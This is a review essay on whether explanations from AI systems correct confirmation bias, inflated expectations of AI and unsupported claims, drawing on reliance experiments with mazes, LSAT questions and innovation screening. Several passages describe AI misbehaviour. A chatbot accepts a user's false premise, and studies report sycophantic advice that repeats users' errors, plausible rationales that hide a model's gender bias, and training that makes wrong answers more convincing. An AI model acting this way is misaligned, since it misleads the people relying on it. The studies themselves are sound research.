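# Explanations as a corrective for confirmation bias, inflated expectations of AI and persuasive claims without evidence

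## The three errors, the kinds of explanation and how correction is measured

An explanation is a statement of why something is so, such as why an answer is right, why a machine behaves as it does or why a rumour is false. Teachers, doctors and journalists use explanations to correct mistaken beliefs, and artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots now include them in many of their answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations make people's beliefs more accurate, with conflicting results. Some researchers hold that an explanation lets people check an answer. Others think it mainly makes the answer more persuasive, or that it helps only when it gives the case against the answer. The beliefs that most need correcting come from confirmation bias, inflated expectations of AI and persuasive claims that lack evidence.

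### Three ways of being wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a survey of several decades of experiments, stressed that people do this unwittingly. They build a one-sided case, as a lawyer does for a client, but without noticing. In one of his everyday examples, someone who suspects they have a particular disease starts to notice the frequent twinges that people normally ignore, picks out the ones that fit, and grows more worried. Reading about the disease can increase the worry, because the reader learns what to look for.

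Confirmation bias affects how people search for, interpret and remember evidence, and Nickerson describes experiments on each. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. People typically guessed something like "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the real rule was broader, such as any numbers in increasing order, every triplet they proposed fit it, so their tests could not expose the mistake. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same video of a girl taking a school test. Viewers rated her above her grade level if they thought she came from a well-off background and below it if they thought she came from a poor one. In Kuhn's work with children and young adults, participants later remembered the evidence as fitting their theories better than it had.

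In probability theory, how far an observation D supports a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), which compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A headache is quite likely if one has a brain tumour, but headaches are also common without one, so the ratio is near 1 and the headache is weak evidence of a tumour. People often make the mistake of considering only the numerator. Prompting can help them do better. In one study that Nickerson cites, participants produced good reasons against their own view once asked, and the "consider the opposite" experiments use a similar request as a remedy.

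An inflated expectation of AI is a belief that a given system is more accurate or capable at a given task than it is. For example, a man whose chatbot writes excellent letters and repairs his spreadsheets might therefore trust it to tell from a phone photograph whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. If it misjudges one mushroom in ten, his expectation is badly inflated. The definition has to name the system as well as the task because models improve so quickly that a belief that overrated last year's chatbot may be accurate about this year's.

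An unsupported claim is one that the available evidence does not justify, however convincing it sounds. For example, a psychic describes a client in terms that would suit almost anybody, the client recognises herself, and this feels like proof of the psychic's powers. In Nickerson's analysis, the client considers how well the description fits her but not how often someone with no special powers would produce an equally good one. An unsupported claim may still be true. The error is believing it more firmly than the evidence warrants, and people can make that error even on subjects they had no earlier opinion about.

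### Automation bias, and all of them at once

Researchers who study AI advice often discuss a fourth tendency, automation bias, which overlaps with the other three and is easy to confuse with them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking carefully. They then make omission errors, missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, or commission errors, following the machine when it is wrong.

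The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but the experimenters made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. On those 12, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was a simulation and the experimenters chose its error rate, so the figures describe how doctors respond to supposed AI advice and cannot be applied directly to a working clinic.

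An inflated expectation is a belief about a machine that can lead to automation bias, which is a way of behaving towards it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they see the system as superior to their own judgement, and helping them form accurate expectations is a possible remedy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that automation bias also depends on attention. A busy nurse with a low opinion of an alarm system may therefore still miss a problem that the alarm fails to detect.

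Confirmation bias depends on whether the advice fits what the person already thinks, whereas automation bias depends on the advice coming from a machine. When a system contradicts its user, automation bias inclines the user to accept the advice and confirmation bias inclines the user to dismiss it. When the system agrees with the user's mistake, both biases incline the user to accept the advice, and an experimenter who sees only the final answer cannot tell which one influenced the user. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach et al., 2024), a study of AI in pathology, adopts the term "false confirmation" for cases in which wrong advice reinforces a judgement that was already wrong.

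All three errors can occur in one conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a man suspects that his new wifi router gives him headaches. He asks a chatbot why routers cause headaches, which is a biased search because the question assumes the answer. Many chatbots would object, but this one accepts the premise and produces three fluent paragraphs on electromagnetic fields and sleep. He now has an unsupported claim that reads as if an expert wrote it. He also has an inflated expectation of the chatbot, because he imagines that it has in effect read all of medicine. He therefore counts its agreement as a second opinion, although the answer mostly repeats his own assumption.

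People do this to each other as well. Nickerson reports that interviewees tend to give answers that suit the interviewer's hypothesis, so an interviewer looking for an extrovert is likely to find one. In chatbots, the tendency to go along with the user is called sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), participants made their own ranking for a survival scenario and then consulted an AI assistant. The more accurate a participant's first ranking, the better the assistant's advice. Advice that repeated more of the participant's errors was also worse, but this is partly because a list with more errors is worse by definition. The first result is more worrying, because the people who most needed correcting tended to get the poorest help.

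### What an explanation explains

The man with the headaches could get three kinds of explanation. The chatbot could explain its answer by giving reasons for blaming the router. A friend could explain how the chatbot generates text, how readily it accepts a false premise and how often it gets medical questions wrong. Or a doctor could explain the claim itself and describe what happens in experiments where participants do not know whether a transmitter is on. Learning how chatbots operate may lower his expectations of them without changing his belief about the router. The doctor's explanation may end that belief and still leave him trusting the chatbot too much about everything else.

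In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) divide explanations from AI systems into local ones, which cover one prediction, and global ones, which cover the behaviour of the whole model. A common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, a list of how much each input moved the prediction. For example, if a lending model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying and gives one applicant 70%, the attribution might add 15 percentage points for her income and 3 for her steady job, and subtract 8 for a late payment, which accounts for the difference of 10. Such a list can mislead because inputs often interact (a late payment may matter less on a high income), and a simple list leaves those interactions out. Bove and colleagues add that SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution methods, rest on different assumptions and can give different lists for the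 same prediction even when neither misrepresents the model.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually give a written rationale instead, which argues for the answer in ordinary prose. A rationale is plausible if it sounds like a good reason, and faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plausible rationale can be unfaithful. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 100 times to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its rationales mentioned skills and character in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its rationales still never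 mentioned gender.

Matton and colleagues use the same swap to define faithfulness. For each element of a question, such as age or gender, they estimate how much the model's answers shift when only that element changes. They also count how often the model's rationales present the element as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures, so a model scores high if the elements it cites most often are those that affect its answers most. The models they tested are several generations old and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the test works on any model that answers questions.

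A rationale can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A correct proof is useful even if the model reached the result another way and wrote the proof afterwards, because a reader can check it line by line. But an employer who wants to know whether a model discriminates needs a faithful rationale, and a merely sensible one is worse than none. Most readers of a chatbot's answer are somewhere between these cases. They cannot check every line, and they take the quality of the argument as a sign that the answer is right. Whether it is one depends on the likelihood ratio. If a model writes equally good rationales for its right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the rationale does not help the reader tell which kind of answer she has.

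### Measuring whether an explanation helped

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 16 reported it. Accuracy does not distinguish between two mistakes that call for opposite remedies. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by getting people to accept more advice.

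An AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, and rejecting a "yes" means answering "no". Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. She is correct on 68 questions: the 60 right answers she accepted and the 8 wrong ones she rejected. The table compares these results with her results under two styles of explanation, A and B. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers she accepts, and underreliance is the share of right answers she rejects.

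| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 12 | 68 | 60% | 25% |
| Explanation A | 72 | 18 | 74 | 90% | 10% |
| Explanation B | 64 | 6 | 78 | 30% | 20% |

Both styles improve her accuracy, but with A she catches only 2 of the system's 20 mistakes, down from 8. She scores better because she accepts more answers from a system that is right four-fifths of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy to expect from someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. If the system is right with probability p and the user accepts a share a of its answers at random, the user's expected accuracy is a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p). With A she accepts 90 answers, and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, exactly her score. Explanation A has removed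 any ability she had to tell good advice from bad. With B she accepts 70 answers and scores 0.78, compared with the 0.62 expected from random acceptance.

The gain from A also depends on the system staying accurate. Suppose the questions get harder and the system is right only half the time, but her habits do not change. She would then be correct on 50% of questions with A, 57.5% with no explanation and 75% with B. Compared with no explanation, A raises her accuracy when the system is right more than two times in three and lowers it when the system is right less often.

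Even with B, she scores below the 80 she would get by accepting every answer unread, because she catches 14 wrong answers but rejects 16 right ones. Beating the system's own score, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, requires her to correct more mistakes than she introduces.

Something like explanation A appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Short written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about three points, so reporting accuracy alone would have made the explanations look successful.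 The results were closer to A when participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. These participants accepted more right advice than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) and caught fewer errors (35.8% against 41.9%). No group averaged above 66.9% correct, while always accepting the advice would have given 75%.

Figures for overreliance from different experiments are often not comparable. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered once on their own before seeing the AI's answer. Some measures use this first answer to separate persuasion from existing agreement. One is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and another is the share in which a person who was right at first kept that answer when the AI was wrong. However, the first answer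 may itself anchor the second. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task. This comparison shows how much people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom, and how much they lose by failing to tell when to follow it.

Accepting and rejecting are all-or-nothing, while belief comes in degrees. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right: of the statements to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% are true. (The calibration gap, a related measure, is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own.) The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns a set of such judgements into one number:

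Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of statements, pᵢ is the probability the person gave to statement i, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Giving 100% to every true statement and 0% to every false one scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten statements, seven of which are true, also scores 0.25, because her overconfidence cancels out the benefit of what she knew.

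Calibration alone is not enough, because a user who gives each of the 100 answers in the example an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 20 are wrong. Her Brier score is 0.16. If persuasive explanations raise her confidence to 95% on every answer, the score worsens to about 0.18. If explanations move her to 90% on the right answers and 40% on the wrong ones, it improves to 0.04, because she is now more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. A correction for any of the three errors must likewise help people tell true claims from false ones. A warning that makes people doubt both equally fails to do this, just as explanation A fails by making them believe both more.

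## The view that explanations help people catch errors by making answers easier to check

An explanation can help people catch a wrong answer by making the answer much quicker to check. Suppose an AI system tells someone which of four exits leads out of a large maze. She could check by solving the maze herself, but that might take several minutes. If the system also draws its route, she can trace it, and if it passes through a wall, she knows not to trust the answer.

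Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify an answer in this way. They compare the drawn route to a certificate in computer science, a solution that is slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to find a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

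If explanations make answers easy to check, even a system that is usually wrong can help. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and an AI system with 10% accuracy. If the explanations let Avery recognise the system's right answers, Avery can accept those and sort the remaining images unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Fok and Weld add that such explanations do not have to be faithful to how the system reached its answers.

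The same style of explanation may help people check answers in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence naming Ulm in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But someone who sees highlighted praise in a film review still can't tell whether the reviewer liked the film, because the last line may call it terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests of AI explanations by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In all five tests where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did no better than the better of the two alone. In the remaining three, the pair did do better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tests when the results were already known, and whether an explanation allows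 verification is partly a matter of judgement.

### Checking as a choice

An explanation that is easy to check helps only people who check it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people seldom think analytically about each piece of AI advice and instead form general rules about when to follow it. By contrast, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. For example, people rarely accept an automatic reply when writing an important email to their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences and reading the reply is easy.

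This would explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much work as judging the meal directly, because people had to estimate each ingredient and add them up. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when checking them took much less effort than doing the task.

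The reasoning can be put as a simplified inequality, which is an illustration and not a formula from their paper. Checking an answer is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × d × V > c

Here p is how accurate the person thinks the system is, d is the chance that checking exposes an error if there is one, V is the value of avoiding the error, and c is the cost of the effort. If p is 0.8, d is 0.5 and V is 1 dollar, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 dollar, or 10 cents. If an explanation makes errors easier to see, raising d to 0.9, checking is worth 18 cents. If it only makes the system seem more accurate, raising p to 0.95 and leaving d at 0.5, checking is worth 2.5 cents.

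A single explanation may both raise trust and make checking easier. With d at 0.9 and p at 0.95, checking is worth 4.5 cents, less than half of what it was worth with no explanation. If the effort of checking is valued at 6 cents with or without the explanation, the person would have checked the bare answer but accepts the explained one unchecked. If the explanation also cuts the effort to 3 cents, she checks and will probably catch any error. An explanation can therefore help or harm, depending on how much effort it saves and how much trust it inspires.

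Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove a similar result about AI advice for a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how reliable the advice is. Advice never makes her decisions worse on average when only two states of the world are possible, such as ill or healthy, but it can when there are three. For example, a treatment might help a patient slightly, help him greatly or harm him, and without advice a doctor would order tests to find out which. Advice can leave her confident enough to skip tests that would have improved her decision. Skipping them is still rational for her because it saves the cost of the tests, but her patients get worse decisions. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions.

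### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their prediction in five studies with 731 online workers. Each worker saw mazes with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some workers saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, which in most conditions was the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

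The first study (340 people) varied the difficulty of the mazes. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve them at a glance. It also made no clear difference on 25-by-25 mazes, although the researchers had expected one. On 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

The second study varied how much effort it took to use the explanation. Some workers got the route in words ("left, left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than workers who saw the highlighted route, on both medium and large mazes, and did no better than workers who had no explanation. The third study made the errors more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this condition accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result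 suggests that people do not follow an AI system once they can see that it is wrong.

In the fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted route again reduced overreliance. The fifth study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They gave up more when the explanation saved them more work. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

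The researchers varied effort and reward directly, so these results are good evidence that both affect overreliance. Higher rewards may not reduce every effect of AI advice, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to leave a question unanswered, and that higher stakes did not significantly reduce this effect.

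Mazes are also close to an ideal case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may come with an argument that has no obvious flaw. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried a more ordinary task, answering questions from Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They attribute this to even the long passages being easy to skim, so that the highlights saved little effort. That fits the theory, but almost any failed experiment could be explained in the same way unless the researchers measure the effort beforehand. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and said, "Maybe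 we need to build some."

Making an explanation easier to use is not always an improvement. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader, reduced overreliance when 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and when 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that other methods that force people to think may work by making it take more effort to simply go along with the AI, which could also explain this result.

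### Difficult because the answer is unclear

Many real decisions are hard because the evidence fits more than one answer, whereas a large maze is hard to solve but has one clear solution. A medical scan, for example, can fit two diagnoses equally well even if it is no more complicated than the previous one. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on decisions of this kind. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

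To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked at how much people disagreed when they had no AI advice:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people guess at random among the five professions, which gives each about 20% of the answers. The 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.1, where 92% of people had chosen the most popular answer, to 0.66, where about 47% had.

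On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights were less likely to accept the AI's wrong prediction than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people who saw highlights accepted the wrong prediction slightly more often. The change in the effect on acceptance across difficulty levels was statistically significant, but a similar pattern in how often people chose the correct profession was not. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the wrong profession more often than people who had no AI advice, so the explanations undid only part of the harm caused by the advice.

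Explanations helped on hard mazes and on easy biographies. In terms of the inequality, a larger maze takes more effort to solve alone, but an error is still easy to see when the route goes through a wall, so d stays high. An ambiguous biography lowers d. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the explanation with. Someone who can see that a biography describes a surgeon will notice that the AI put too much weight on the word "university", but someone undecided between surgeon and professor may take the same highlight as a reason to choose professor.

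The kind of explanation probably also matters. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but they give people little help in judging whether its answer is right. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, feature-based explanations like these increased overreliance, and people did better with explanations that showed examples. Zhang and colleagues also paid only a penny for each correct answer, which gave people little reason to check the model's answers.

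### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

The strongest recent result for this view comes from a study of explanations written by a large language model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers in one of four formats, with 20 students per format, and earned 10 shekels for each question the student answered correctly. The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked the right one.

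| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only the answers. An explanation that merely persuades would not do both. Their scores were 24 percentage points higher, with about 16 points coming from accepting more right answers and about 8 from correcting more errors. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors.

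The evidence on corrections is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each group had 80 chances to correct an error (20 students with four wrong answers each), so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is from 22 corrections to 38. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is stronger, because Cohen and colleagues compared the groups directly and found that accuracy was significantly higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with each of the alternatives.

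Explanations did not help in their other task, which used visual puzzles where people see a grid of shapes that follow a hidden rule and choose the missing piece. In a study of 100 students, those without AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. Students who read an explanation by a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, although this difference fell just short of significance.

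In a smaller study, 27 students answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but have to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture before they can test it. This fits the cost-benefit account and resembles the difference between the highlighted and written maze routes. But the two tasks also used different models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes told it the numbers in advance. Poor explanations may account for some of the difference between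 the tasks. The LSAT result therefore shows that a good written explanation can help people catch errors, but not which feature of the task made this possible.

### Questions nobody in the room can check

Fok and Weld, who defend this view, concede that in most tasks, including many important ones, no explanation makes answers easy to check. For instance, no explanation can confirm that a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Other questions have definite answers, but the person asking does not know enough to recognise them.

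An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how much that knowledge matters. It showed high-school graduates AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might solve the problem given time, or could not solve it. The table compares the 25 people who saw only the answers with the 25 who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer.

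| What participants said about the problem | Judged correctly, answer only | Judged correctly, answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Might solve it given time | 47.4% | 61.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% |

The explanation helped most on problems that people thought they could solve with more time. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because these people had the knowledge to follow the argument and the explanation saved them the work of constructing it. On problems they could not solve, people with an explanation did about as well as chance. Of the answers they judged to be right, 53.6% were wrong, compared with 54.3% for people who saw no explanation. Longer explanations may do slightly better, since another group that read the model's full reasoning correctly judged 58.9% of the answers to problems they could not solve. But all these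 subgroups are small, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for them.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar pattern among readers who could already judge the answers without help. They asked 19 undergraduates with good mathematical skills to judge AI answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. AI judges that had to respond at once improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justification. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without the justification and 90.8% with it, a gain of about six points.

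Better models may not solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges in place of people to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to give the least useful justifications, and the weakness was mainly in justifications for wrong answers. In one small model, training on people's preferences between answers seems to have made errors harder to spot. Of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that fooled the judges without a justification, the judges caught 71.7% when they saw a justification from the model before this training, but only 60.2% after it. If this holds for people and for newer models, progress in AI would raise p and lower d. People would meet fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them, so they would have less and less reason to check.

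New information helped the judges, but rewriting justifications in a clearer style or adding expressions of confidence did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. Either method can help someone check an answer even if they could not have judged the original argument, as long as the added information is reliable.

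In *Show me the evidence* (Warren and Shklovski, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with AI advice and could open the underlying evidence. They consistently relied on the evidence to test the advice, but used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, so they had little protection against a wrong explanation that read well.

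## The view that explanations make people trust answers whether or not they are right

The psychologist Derek Koehler found that giving people an explanation of why a claim might be true makes them think it more likely. Weld and Bansal (2018) cite this finding in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a survey of ways to make AI systems understandable, and add that the effect is stronger when the explanation follows the same pattern as earlier ones. If explanations of AI advice have the same effect, they will make people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, and people will have less reason to look for mistakes.

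Extra detail in an explanation should often make people trust an answer less, by the rules of probability. "The bridge will close next year" must be at least as probable as "the bridge will close next year because inspectors will find rust in its cables", since the second can be true only if the first is. Yet Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a vivid, concrete scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. Weld and Bansal ask whether explanation systems should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them. A simple, plausible but improbable story may be the best way to get someone to accept a computer's conclusion.

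People also treat a good explanation as a sign of competence, which is often sensible when the explainer is a person. Suppose a mechanic's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and he can explain 90% of his right diagnoses fluently but only 30% of his wrong ones. His right diagnoses are then three times as likely as his wrong ones to come with a fluent explanation, so hearing one raises the odds that he is right from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. A chatbot that is also right 80% of the time may explain all its answers fluently. Its fluency is no evidence that an answer is right, and the probability stays at 80%. A customer who judges the chatbot as she would judge the mechanic will be 92% confident in every answer, including the 20% that are wrong.

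Some explanations exist mainly to win trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. That programme made users' trust its central aim, and an explanation can win trust without helping anyone notice a mistake.

### The first experiments on AI advice

Researchers who hold this view often cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021). According to *Quality Without Usefulness* by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), that study found that explanations led people to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. Buçinca and colleagues list it with four other studies in which people who received wrong advice, even with explanations, made worse decisions than they would have made with no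 AI. This shows only that explanations failed to undo the harm of bad advice, which is a weaker result than the finding by Bansal's team that explanations added to the harm.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a strategy game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. None reduced the errors people made by relying too heavily on the system, and some increased them. But explanations saved time and often raised accuracy. As with explanation A in the earlier example, accuracy can rise along with these errors if the system is usually right. Vered and colleagues concluded that explanations were beneficial overall, though the benefits depended heavily on the context.

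### Judging entries to an innovation challenge

A more realistic test used entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects on social problems. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries, making 3,002 decisions in total. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and the third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were members of a wider community of screeners.

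Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Adding rationales increased agreement further but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with recommendations alone. Agreement was highest when the rationale was persuasive and the AI's judgements were consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues infer that evaluators used a coherent story as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right.

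The value of the AI's advice is less clear, because accounts of the experiment differ. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. The trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. In this version, rationales discouraged evaluators from rightly rejecting the AI's recommendations ("productive overrides") by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". They also led evaluators to turn down more entries that a panel of experts would have advanced.

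Greater compliance can change who is harmed by mistakes without changing overall quality. Suppose a rationale persuades an evaluator to follow ten more recommendations to reject, half of them wrong. She makes as many correct decisions as before, but five good entries are now eliminated and five weak ones no longer take up anyone's time. This could hurt a competition looking for unusual ideas, because later judges can still drop a weak entry but will never see a rejected one.

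The rationales may add little persuasion on average. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's article about the newer version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, and 54% of the time in the group that didn't. If so, most of the compliance came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection. A "wrong" rejection is one that the expert panel disagreed with, and the article says the panel had four members. Nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

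The early reception of the experiment shows how easily people can mistake compliance for success. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the first version, called recommendations with rationales particularly effective on the evidence that evaluators followed them more often.

### Narratives about a model's predictions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They gave 320 people recruited online 20 short profiles each. Half judged whether an adult earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive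 or extremely persuasive style. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

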